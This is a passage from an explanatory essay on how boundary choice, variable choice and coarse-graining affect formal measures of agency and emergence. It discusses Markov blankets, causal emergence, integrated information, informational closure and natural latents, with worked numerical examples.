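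### The dispute over the free energy principle

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that the literature used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly. The other requires that, in the system's long-run statistics, the inside and the outside at any one moment be independent given the boundary. They prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

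A snapshot of a system can't show whether the inside and the outside influence each other directly. Suppose the boundary is a fresh coin flip at each step, and the inside and the outside both copy its previous value. They never influence each other directly, yet they are equal in every snapshot, and the boundary's current value doesn't explain the match. Now suppose the outside is the fresh coin flip and the inside copies the outside's previous value. The outside influences the inside directly, but their values in any snapshot are independent.

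Biehl and colleagues also question the labels "sensory" and "active". Some versions of the theory combine the no-direct-influence condition with a ban on certain circulating flows between the parts. Sensory states then cannot directly influence the inside, and active states cannot directly influence the outside. The parts form a chain from outside to sensory to active to inside, which does not fit the usual roles of senses and muscles. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these observations are correct but none defeats the principle.

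In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often the two definitions coincide in linear systems with weak interactions, the simplest kind to which the theory could apply. The inside and outside of these systems influenced each other only through sensory and active states. To a first approximation, such systems have blankets. In the next approximation, the inside and outside are linked whenever both respond to the same boundary variable, as in the system above, unless several such links cancel. Weakly coupled loops in which each part influences only the next one around the loop are among the exceptions, but Aguilera and colleagues conclude that exact blankets require particular combinations of parameters. The theory also requires that no flows circulate between the parts, which makes the interactions between them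 symmetric. Aguilera and colleagues don't expect this symmetry in living things, which affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them.

*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) defends the approach by deriving exact conditions under which blankets do follow from missing interactions. Heins and Da Costa also note that calling such systems rare presupposes a distribution over possible systems. If each component interacts with only a few neighbours, the terms that would link inside and outside vanish with high probability as the number of components grows. This is a fair reply to a claim about rarity, but it brings back the problem of priors, now over physical systems instead of goals. They leave for future work whether realistic models meet their conditions.

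Another reply changes the definition. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that much of the critics' mathematics is right and conjectures that the principle survives if it describes whole histories instead of snapshots. This removes the difficulty in the system with b, x and y. Given the entire history of b, x and y vary only through their independent noises, so their correlation is zero for every c. The same change resolves the problem in the first coin example, and the second correctly has no blanket under the new definition.

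Markov blankets are very common. Beck and Ramstead (2025), who work within the free energy approach, concede in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. In a row of cells where each cell affects only its neighbours, any segment has one. So a blanket can show that a proposed division is possible, but not that the segment is a thing, let alone an agent.

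Bruineberg and colleagues raise an objection that applies however common blankets are. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between an agent and its environment. The variables that screen off movement in the alarm example help someone calculate probabilities, but nobody thinks they form a physical boundary. Treating a blanket as a real boundary requires assuming that the model's structure matches the world's, which doesn't follow from the mathematics. One of the replies, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), suggests a continuum of readings instead of a sharp divide. Even so, a modeller who uses a blanket to decide where an agent ends needs an argument for reading it as a real boundary.

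### Boundaries that move

Critics have also objected that flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings, so no fixed set of particles can be their boundary. Beck and Ramstead let the boundary move. Their algorithm labels every observed element, at every moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from object to environment. The algorithm also fits a few hidden variables that summarise each part. To choose among the many available blankets, Beck and Ramstead use an extra principle, a preference for the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole system.

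They tested it on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and knocks one out at the far end. An older method based on forces, which keeps boundaries fixed, always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm commonly found two different answers:

- The moving balls are the object and the still balls are the environment. The boundary consists of balls in the middle of a collision, so most of the time it is empty.
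- The still balls are the boundary. The ball swinging on one side is the object and the ball swinging on the other is the environment.

Both answers are sensible, and Beck and Ramstead note that people see the toy in both ways. Swapping "object" and "environment" in the second answer would change nothing, because the definition of a blanket treats the two sides alike. Measuring agency requires specifying which side is the agent, and the blanket doesn't identify it.

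On simulated fuses, the algorithm usually labelled the moving flame as the object. It sometimes labelled the burned part of the fuse instead, but this scored worse on the statistical criterion used to compare fits, so in this case the criterion gives a reason to prefer one boundary over the other. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, the algorithm was allowed up to eleven objects and used five. It labelled the cell's membrane as two different objects, one before and one after the membrane grew rotating arms and its behaviour changed.

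Beck and Ramstead say that their approach removes the need for arbitrary, user-specified boundaries. The user still chooses what to measure, how many objects to allow and how many hidden variables each one gets. These choices are easier to defend than a boundary drawn by hand, because the user can test them by checking how simply the resulting model describes the data. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labelled objects have any metaphysical significance. This version of their approach also assumes linear dynamics, which they say makes it unreliable for prediction.

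### Individuals and autonomy

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) treats individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future, and uses information theory to measure how much they carry. The result depends on which aggregate is measured. Suppose two cells hold independent random bits and swap them at every step. A cell's present value doesn't help predict its own next value, so each cell alone carries 0 bits forward, while the pair carries 2. If the cells keep their bits instead, each carries 1 bit and the pair still carries 2.

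We can't determine from the total alone how far an individual extends, because adding an unrelated cell that never changes always raises the total by one bit. Comparing the whole with its parts supports treating the swapping cells as one individual, because the swapping pair carries 2 bits more than its cells do separately, while the unchanging pair carries no more. But the modeller has to choose to make this comparison.

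*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) applies a related idea to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. Patterns in these grids have no membranes, and a grid may contain two exact copies of one pattern, which no measure of their information can tell apart. The paper therefore separates individuals by intervention and measures how much information they share when something disturbs them. The number of individuals still depends on a parameter, k, and individuals appear, split and merge as k varies. The paper uses the range of k over which a split persists as a graded measure of individuality. A split that persists over a wide range depends little on the modeller's choice of k. Abel and colleagues count individuality among the features of agency that depend on a frame.

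Intervention also matters for autonomy, roughly the degree to which a system determines its own behaviour. Two devices might both alternate between left and right, one by reversing its own last move and the other by following an external clock. Their behaviour is identical, and in a record of either device, each move perfectly predicts the next.

| System | Shared by successive moves in the record | Effect of setting the present state at random |
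|---|---|---|
| Device that reverses its own move | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Device that follows a clock, clock outside | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Device that follows a clock, clock inside | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last column shows how much information the system's present state, when set at random, provides about its next state. By this measure, the device that follows a clock is autonomous only if the clock counts as part of it. MEG would give both devices the same score for any goal about their moves, because MEG depends only on behaviour and outcomes.

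Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared candidate measures on agents that differ internally but solve the same problem. These simple agents evolved in simulation to complete a navigation task, in versions with and without a need for associative memory. Their internal wiring evolved independently in each run, so successful agents had different structures. Albantakis analysed their structure, information flow, causal organisation and dynamics. Some measures reflected the demands of the task and the agent's input-output behaviour, while others reflected internal differences. The two kinds of measure can therefore give different results for agents that perform equally well. More performance data won't settle which kind to use, because that depends on whether internal structure should count.

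The same kind of measure can give different results depending on which part of an agent one analyses. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* evaluates small evolved networks in two ways. One counts causal relations across the whole "brain", including sensors and motors. The other considers only the main complex, the group of elements that is most integrated according to integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts. The main complex can contain at most the four hidden elements, so it always excludes the sensors and motors. A network that only passes signals forward from sensors to motors can have many causal relations and still have no main complex. Researchers can calculate this inner boundary using the theory, but they first have to decide that integration is what makes something a single system.

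## The level of description

Two modellers who agree on the variables and the boundary can still describe the system in different amounts of detail. One might record a room's temperature to the nearest degree, while the other records only whether it is warm or cold. One might treat a mouse's walk as a single choice, while the other treats it as fifty steps. Coarse-graining means redescribing a system with fewer states by grouping detailed states. It resembles the actor-critic example, in which a smaller model turned two agents into one, but that model dropped variables instead of merging states.

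The number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of states. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, count 5 for three states, 15 for four and 4,140 for eight. Ten states allow 115,975. With so many candidates, anyone who scores every grouping and keeps the best may pick one that scored well by chance.

For example, suppose a system has four states and always moves to one of the four at random, so its present state gives no information about the next. An experimenter sets it to each state once and records where it goes. When the states are sorted into two groups, the results may show a perfect pattern by chance, with each group always leading to a single group and the two leading to different ones. The chance of this is about 12% for a grouping chosen beforehand, but 66% if the experimenter tries all seven ways of making two groups and keeps the best. Ten trials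 of each state bring the latter chance below one in a billion, but larger systems need far more data. Liu and Zhang (2026) warn in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that maximising over many candidates can favour a fit that doesn't generalise, and they recommend checking the result on separate data.

### One action listed three times

Even without a search, the level of detail can change a goal score. The flawless mouse scores 0.69 when its actions are left and right. Suppose the modeller instead lists three ways of going left, at slightly different angles, and one way of going right. All three left actions lead to the same cell, and the mouse behaves as before.

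- When the cheese is on the right, the goal predicts the mouse's move with certainty, and uniform guessing gives it a probability of ¼. The difference is log 4 = 1.39.
- When the cheese is on the left, the goal predicts a left move but not which one, so each gets ⅓. Uniform guessing gives each ¼. The difference is log(4/3) = 0.29.

The average is 0.84. The 80% mouse also gains, going from 0.19 to 0.25.

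The score changes because the uniform baseline assigns equal probability to each listed action, which now implies that a mouse without goals goes left three quarters of the time. If the modeller also lists three ways of going right, left and right become equally likely again and the score returns to 0.69. Unequal lists arise easily in practice, for instance when a robot's steering has 30 settings to the left and 10 to the right.

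One could also restore 0.69 by repairing the baseline, giving each of the three ways of going left a weight of 1/6 and going right a weight of 1/2. But the modeller first has to decide which actions are equivalent, and that depends on what else the model includes, since one of the three angles might tire the mouse more than the others.

Dividing time more finely has a larger effect. Suppose the mouse has exactly ten steps to reach cheese that is ten steps down a corridor. If the model has one decision, whether to walk to the cheese, a mouse that gets there scores 0.69. If every step is a decision between forward and back, only one sequence in 1,024 reaches the cheese, and the same walk scores 10 log 2 = 6.93. Scores are therefore comparable only between systems described with the same time step.

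### When less detail gives a higher score

Both of those changes raised the score by adding detail. Effective information, the quantity that separated the self-reversing device from the one following a clock, can rise when the modeller removes detail. With the present state set at random and every state equally likely, it is:

EI = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once the present state is known

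*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes an example with four states. Three of them lead at random to one another or to themselves, and the fourth always leads to itself.

1. In the detailed description, each state gets a probability of ¼. The next state is then also equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty.
2. If the present state is one of the three, the next is equally likely to be any of those three, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it is the fourth, no uncertainty remains. The average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits.
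3. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
4. Now group the three wandering states together. There are two states, each gets a probability of ½, and each always leads to itself. The effective information is 1 bit.

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that when grouping raises effective information, the system shows causal emergence, meaning that its causal relationships are stronger at the higher level. For example, in a system with one state that stays put, grouping raises the score from 0.54 bits to 1 bit when there are seven wandering states, and from 0.01 bits to 1 bit when there are 999.

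Hoel explains the gain by splitting effective information into two factors, size and effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when every state leads reliably to its own distinct next state. Grouping always reduces size, but it can raise effectiveness enough to outweigh the loss. In the four-state system, size falls from 2 to 1 while effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 1. Grouping also raises effective information, from 2.43 to 3 bits, in a network of six logic gates with no randomness, because many of the network's detailed states lead to the same next state.

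### Where the extra information comes from

The two calculations for the four-state system assign different probabilities to the present state. Giving the two groups equal weight means giving the detailed states weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and ½, the same weights that corrected the mouse's baseline. With these weights, the uncertainty about the next detailed state is 1.79 bits, and knowing the present state reduces it to 0.79 bits. The detailed score is therefore also 1 bit.

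| Weights for setting the present state | Four detailed states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for the four states | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Equal for the two groups | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within each row, grouping makes no difference. The claimed gain appears only when we compare the top left figure with the bottom right one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in his blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He thinks the argument comes down to normalisation. If both levels use compatible weights, knowing the detailed state is always at least as informative as knowing the group, because anyone who knows the state can work out the group.

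Hoel doesn't dispute the arithmetic in his 2016 paper. He writes that choosing a grouped model "warps" the distribution of interventions, and he compares this to coding messages for a noisy channel. Sending four different signals through the four-state system produces many errors, while sending only two produces none. The system's channel capacity, which is the most information it can transmit under any choice of input probabilities, is 1 bit. So grouping gives good input probabilities here, but it transmits no more information than the detailed description does with the same probabilities.

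In *Causal Emergence* (2022), the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee make a related criticism. They object that the uniform distribution comes from outside the system, and that the method's averaging allows interventions with ambiguous effects. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type of cholesterol goes up, because one type raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it.

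Choosing the grouping with the highest effective information can produce an ambiguous group. Suppose states 1 and 2 each lead at random to 1 or 2. State 3 leads to state 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to 1 or 2. State 4 always stays put. Effective information is 0.73 bits for the four separate states and 0.89 bits when states 1, 2 and 3 are grouped, the highest of any grouping. But "put the system in the group" has no definite effect, because the chance of moving to state 4 is 10% from state 3 and zero from states 1 and 2. Hoel's method averages over the three members, which gives 3.3%.

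Eberhardt and Lee also show that grouping the states and then running the system for several steps can give a different answer from running it first and grouping afterwards. In this example, the grouped model is the best-scoring description, but it is badly wrong about the system's long-run behaviour. It has a 3.3% chance of moving to state 4 at every step, so it predicts a 97% chance that the system will be there after 100 steps. In the detailed model, the system never returns to state 3 after leaving it, and the chance of reaching state 4 is 3.3% on the first step and zero from then on.

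Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that effective information measures something useful but denies that it shows extra causal power at the higher level. Any intervention on a group is also an intervention on some detailed state, and only our description has changed. On this view the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what we can explain and predict. Dewhurst compares it with Dennett's "real patterns", regularities that a higher-level description captures more efficiently than a complete list of details.

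### Counting atoms in a light switch

In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies to Aaronson that shared weights have absurd consequences. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to know how many arrangements of atoms correspond to "up" and to "down". If "up" had a thousand times as many, weighting every arrangement equally would give a perfect switch a score of 0.01 bits instead of 1.

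This is a good reason to give the two positions equal weight, as an experimenter running a randomised trial would. But I don't think it establishes a gain, because if each position gets half the weight, a description that lists every arrangement of atoms also scores 1 bit. Hoel answers that anyone who weights the arrangements this way is already treating the detailed level as if it were the grouped one. That may be true, but then the gain depends on which interventions we consider natural at each level, and we can't determine that from the system's transition probabilities.

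Hoel's 2016 paper suggests that the weights could also come from nature. If something in the surroundings puts the four-state system into each group equally often, then equal weights for the groups describe what happens to it. Aaronson points out that unknown interventions could equally well produce many other distributions. Observing a particular system's inputs could settle which distribution applies, but the score would then measure the system together with its usual surroundings.

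Hoel does accept the criticism that nobody has proved effective information is the only correct measure of causal strength, and that a better measure might not show the effect.

### Dividing by the number of states

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, a later version of the theory, Hoel (2025) replaces the original score with the effectiveness factor alone, which is effective information divided by log₂ of the number of states. Hoel acknowledges that the original theory relied on equal weights, which he still recommends but no longer requires. He reports that gains in the new score can survive even when the grouped weights come directly from the detailed ones.

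They do survive in the four-state system, as the following calculations show. The last two rows use the start and end of one of Hoel's examples, in which eight states form two groups of four and gradually become more distinct.

| System and weights | Effective information, detailed → grouped | New score, detailed → grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Four states, equal weights at each level | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 1.00 |
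| Four states, shared weights | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.41 → 0.81 |
| Eight states, random movement within each group | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| Eight states, each stays put | 3.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

With shared weights, the grouped description contains no more information than before. Its score doubles because we divide 0.81 by 1 instead of 2. The new version therefore meets the objection about weights by rewarding descriptions with fewer states. It also gives a score of 1 to both a light switch and a dial with 256 brightness settings. In 2016, Hoel had considered it an advantage of effective information that it gives the switch 1 bit and the dial 8. Hoel now regards the size factor as unnecessary once an analysis covers several levels, though a modeller who wants a single level can put it back.

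The 2025 theory also rejects groupings whose behaviour over time is inconsistent with the detailed system. A strict check of this kind would exclude the group that wrongly predicted a 97% chance of reaching state 4. Liu and Zhang describe another correction from later work, which requires the groups to predict the detailed states to an accuracy that the modeller must choose.

Hoel no longer looks for one correct level either. In the new theory, the modeller merges states step by step, from the most detailed description to a coarse one, and measures how much each level adds to the score. The modeller has to choose which states to merge at each step. Jansma and Hoel remove that choice by comparing each grouping of states with every finer grouping that can be merged into it. In a five-state system with 52 possible groupings, only five added to the score, and the intuitive division into a source,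 a cycle and a pair of end states added the most. Scores can differ even between groupings with the same number of groups. One of their six-state systems scores 0.63 at the most detailed level, 0.84 when suitable pairs of states are merged to form three groups, and 0.13 under another division into three groups.

The calculation still needs a most detailed level, exact transition probabilities and a set of weights. Jansma and Hoel assume the first two are known and use equal weights at every level. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) instead fixes the probabilities of the groups and spreads each group's probability as evenly as possible over its members. In the four-state system, equal probabilities for the groups would again give weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and ½. The paper warns that the results of a badly chosen intervention might reflect the intervention more than the system.

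### Integrated information

Integrated information depends on the level of description in another way. It compares a whole with its parts, so someone has to specify the parts. The measure comes from a theory of consciousness, but the results here are about the formula and would hold whatever it measured.

The problem appears in a simplified version, where a system cycles through four states in a fixed order and so has 2 bits of effective information. We describe each state by the values of two on/off parts, then subtract from the 2 bits the information that each part carries about its own next value.

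| Description of the same cycle | Carried by the parts separately | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, in the order 00, 10, 11, 01 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two parts, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One part with four values | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, the right-hand part alternates between 0 and 1, so its current value is enough to predict its next one. If the states are positions of two physical switches, those switches determine which of the first two rows applies. A modeller who starts from brain recordings has more freedom, because they have to decide what counts as one element. Hoel notes that the full measure can also peak at a grouped level.

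Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano have argued that integrated information is not well defined for physical systems in general, because the calculation requires discrete parts and states, which physical systems don't always have. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker found a problem that remains even when everyone agrees on the parts. The full calculation involves searching for the option with the smallest or largest value, and several options can tie. The tied options can lead to different final values, sometimes zero for one and above zero for another, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. A program that outputs a single value therefore depends on a way of breaking ties that isn't part of the theory.

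*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) splits effective information in a way that explicitly depends on how the causes are divided into parts. It defines synergy as the information that several causes provide together beyond what each provides alone. Suppose a light comes on when exactly one of two switches is up. Neither switch alone gives any information about the light, but together they give 1 bit, so the synergy is 1 bit. If we describe the pair as a single switch with four positions, it still gives 1 bit, but the synergy is zero.

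Yang and colleagues prove that the finest division of the variables always gives the largest synergy, and they use that division to score a whole system. This settles which division to use, but the modeller still chooses the variables to start from. Their method also sets the inputs independently and at random, so the synergy is still 1 bit even if the people in a house always flip both switches together and the light never comes on.

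### Agency at a stated level

Liu and Zhang define emergence relative to a particular property and a particular coarse-graining, which sets the level of description. The coarse-graining must be of a permitted type, do more than rename things, and improve the property. In one of their examples, they average neighbouring corners of an irregular shape to reduce it from 81 corners to 9. The distance from perfect mirror-type symmetry falls from 0.53 to 0.04, but the distance from perfect rotational symmetry rises from 7.2 to 7.8, so whether symmetry has emerged depends on which of the two properties is selected. They recommend justifying the property and the permitted coarse-grainings before looking for a favourable result. Choosing the best coarse-graining, they add, only partly removes the dependence on the observer, since several can tie.

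Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, apply a similar approach to agency. They record a system's state S, its action A and the next state S′, and require three things of an agent:

- Choice: the state doesn't fully determine the action.
- Effect: the action gives information about the next state beyond what the present state gives.
- Asymmetry: predicting S′ from S and A is harder or easier than working out S and A from S′.

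The uncertainties in the last condition differ by H(S′) − H(S, A), where H is entropy. If the system's statistics are steady over time, H(S′) equals H(S). The difference is then −H(A | S), the negative of the uncertainty about the action given the state, so the asymmetry condition only repeats the choice condition.

Choice depends on how finely the modeller records the state. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees. Its thermostat turns the heater on at 18 and 19, which raises the temperature by two degrees, and off at 20 and 21, which lets the temperature fall by two.

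| How the modeller records the temperature | Choice | Effect | Asymmetry | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every degree | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| 19 and 20 count as the same | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | −0.5 bits | Yes |

With the coarser record, the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off in the same recorded state, and whether it is on affects what happens next. The thermostat passes all three tests because the modeller has left out the information that determines its action. Hafez and colleagues state that their conditions apply at the chosen level of description, so this doesn't contradict their theory. But a verdict of "agent" might reflect a coarse measurement.

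Their main score, called bi-predictability, divides the information that S and A give about S′ by the sum of the entropies of all three. For a system without actions, they leave A out. The score also depends on how often we measure. If someone tosses a fair coin every ten seconds and we record which side is up every second, the score is 0.36, because the coin usually hasn't been tossed again between recordings. If we record it every ten seconds, the score is zero.

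Hafez and colleagues tested the score on a simulated double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, sampled 1,000 times a second. They divided each variable into 16 equal ranges and analysed the data in windows of 300 samples, or 0.3 seconds. To check robustness, they also compared two batches of simulations with different settings, one with coarser ranges and shorter windows. The average scores were 0.476 and 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. The batches agree well, but both come from the same densely sampled motion.

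The researchers had to simplify much more for a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and 6 action variables. They divided each variable's values into three ranges and grouped the variables by body part. Using four ranges made the entropy estimates unreliable, and ranges chosen to hold equal numbers of samples gave flat, uninformative results. The robot scored 0.33, which they interpret as reflecting a loss that comes with being able to act.

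Another possible explanation is the small size of the windows. Three ranges for each of 17 variables allow about 129 million states, but each window contains only 300 samples. If every sample had its own unique state, action and next state, all three entropies would equal log₂ 300, and the score would be exactly ⅓ however the robot behaved. The robot's data can't be quite that sparse, because the asymmetry would then be zero, and it was measured at −0.56. Hafez and colleagues also consider their estimates reliable. Still, repeating the calculation with the next states randomly shuffled would help test this explanation, because shuffling destroys any real connection between action and outcome. If the score stayed near 0.33, it would mostly reflect the choice of ranges and windows.

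## Whether some variables and levels are better than others

The thermostat passed Hafez and colleagues' test for agency only when the modeller recorded 19 and 20 degrees as the same state. One could reply that this was a bad grouping. Perhaps facts about the world, or about the system itself, make certain variables and levels of detail better than others, and modellers who used those would agree about which things are agents. To turn this reply into a method, we need a criterion for good descriptions that doesn't depend on the modeller's taste.

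### Groupings that predict their own future

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use computer software as their model of a good high-level description. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on what the electrons in its transistors are doing. They call a grouping of detailed states informationally closed if the past of the grouped states predicts their future as well as the full detail would. They also define causal closure, which roughly means that the grouped states capture every difference that matters to their future, and prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

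For a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one, there is a simple test called strong lumpability. For every pair of groups A and B, it requires that

P(next state is in B | present state is i) is the same for every state i in A

The thermostat's room goes from 18 degrees to 20 and back, or from 19 to 21 and back.

| Grouping | What happens next | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
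| 18; 19 and 20; 21 | 19 goes to 21, but 20 goes to 18 | No |
| 18 and 19; 20 and 21 | Each group always leads to the other | Yes |
| 18 and 21; 19 and 20 | Each group always leads to the other | Yes |
| All four together | The group always leads to itself | Yes |

The top row shows the grouping that made the thermostat an agent. Seven of the 15 possible groupings pass the closure test, and the thermostat isn't an agent under any of them. In a closed grouping, once you know the present recorded state, the full detail doesn't help predict the next recorded state. An action determined by that detail can't help either, so it fails Hafez and colleagues' effect condition. Closed records therefore give the same result as the most detailed record for any machine whose detailed state fixes its action. The closure test also rules out the ambiguous group selected by effective information in the previous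 section, because its members had different chances of leaving.

This still leaves seven groupings of the thermostat to choose from. One puts all four temperatures in a single state, whose future can be predicted perfectly because the recorded state never changes. A record of pure noise can also be closed. For example, if a system consists of a clock and an unrelated coin tossed at every step, a record of the coin alone is closed because no further detail about the present would help predict the next toss.

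Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by finding the simplest machine that could produce each grouped record. Noise and the one-state grouping both need only a machine with one state, so they count as the same trivial computation. Two copies of one process also count as one. This leaves a hierarchy of nested levels, and the modeller still has to pick among them. The modeller could use effective information to do so, but only after someone had chosen the weights.

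Whether a grouping passes also depends on the time step. If we record the thermostat's room only every second step, the recorded temperature never changes and all 15 groupings pass, including the bad one.

We also cannot check closure from the grouped record alone. Suppose a machine displays one fair coin flip while it already holds the next. Its display looks like a self-contained series of random flips, but anyone who can see the stored flip can predict the next display with certainty. The display is only weakly lumpable, meaning the grouped record has no memory for some starting probabilities but may have memory for others. A grouping that seems closed may therefore turn out not to be when we measure the system in more detail. Rosas and colleagues say that their causal interpretation is guaranteed only when the detailed level is fully observed.

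### Summaries that different observers can share

Another approach is to look for concepts that different observers would be able to translate into their own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with data split into parts. They call a variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the variable, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from any single part.

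The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. You can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help you predict that of a distant chunk.

Their translation theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each explains the link between the parts with a hidden variable that satisfies mediation, but their variables may differ. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

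1. Suppose that Alice's variable is natural. Each part then reveals it, so it belongs to the information that the parts share. All of that shared information passes through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.
2. Now suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use the first part itself as his variable, since the parts are trivially independent once you know one of them. He could equally use the second part. Alice's variable must be a function of either choice, so each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

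It follows that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. Two modellers who agree on the parts and both use natural latents can therefore differ only in how they label the values, which is a strong answer to the charge that the choice of variables is arbitrary.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose the parts share at most ε₁ bits of information once we know Bob's variable, and each part alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. Then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

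They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias that someone flips 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Bob's variable is the coin's exact bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always reveals this too, unless the coin is close to fair. A batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful cases lie between 0.47 and 0.53. These are about 6% of coins, each with about one bit of uncertainty. The exact calculation gives an average of 0.058 bits over all coins. By the theorem, Bob's variable then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

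The translation doesn't work in the other direction, because knowing which side came up more often says little about the exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent over two halves of a long series of rolls. For the coin, how good the approximation is depends on how precisely we record the bias, as these estimates show:

| What we record about the bias | Information the batches still share | Uncertainty after seeing one batch |
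|---|---|---|
| Whether it favours heads or tails | 2.9 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Which tenth of the range it falls in | 1.0 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Its exact value | 0 bits | Unlimited |

A more precise record comes closer to mediation but further from redundancy, so the modeller has to decide which error matters more.

### How to split the data

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to split the data into parts. If each flip is a separate part, the bias fails the redundancy condition badly, because one flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many observations into a few large parts, which usually gives much better error bounds.

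Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, criticised earlier versions of the theory for this dependence. They describe two particles that are always on the same side of zero. The particles' positions share information, but their centre of mass and the distance between them need not share any. Physicists use both descriptions, and Chan, Lang and Jenner see no good theory of which one is right.

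Two ways of splitting the same data can give unrelated natural latents. Suppose a pair of particles is near +10 or −10, with equal probability, and each particle independently sits one unit to the left or right of that point.

- If we split the data by particle, the natural latent is which side of zero the pair is on. Either position reveals the side, and given the side, the positions are independent.
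- If we split the data into the midpoint and the gap, the gap no longer reveals the side. The natural latent is now whether the particles are in the same place. The gap shows this directly, and the midpoint does too, because it is ±10 when they are apart and ±9 or ±11 when they are together.

Both are exact natural latents, but knowing one tells you nothing about the other.

Wentworth replies that physical influence is local, which is a strong reason to split data by region of space. Splitting by region works well for the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The contents of either the left or the right cell are enough to tell whether the mouse got the cheese, because it has the cheese exactly when that cell contains both or neither. If the data is instead split into the cheese's position and the mouse's position, neither part is enough.

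Splitting by region can also fail. A comment on the post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that a small chunk of an animal usually doesn't show whether the animal is a dog or a cat, unless it contains DNA. The evidence lies in how the chunks fit together. The same may be true of agency, since a single muscle or nerve cell doesn't show what an animal is trying to do.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that information theory doesn't account for how much computation a translation takes. Bob's variable might determine Alice's only through a code that nobody can break, so the translation would exist but be useless in practice.

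### Whether the useful concepts depend on the goal

Even if the world contains natural summaries, a particular system might not use them. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle", even though they differ only in their goals and not in their abilities or what they see.

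This would be awkward for a measure of agency, because we need variables to infer a system's goal. If the right variables depend on the goal, we can't choose them before we infer it.

In the comments, Wentworth answers that any environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. He says a highly capable and general agent needs nearly all of them, while a narrower agent uses a subset that depends partly on its goals and senses. If that is right, a modeller could start from the full set without knowing the agent's goal. The modeller would still need to find out which abstractions a narrow system uses, and most of the disputed cases, such as thermostats, are narrow systems.

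### Variables that support causal claims

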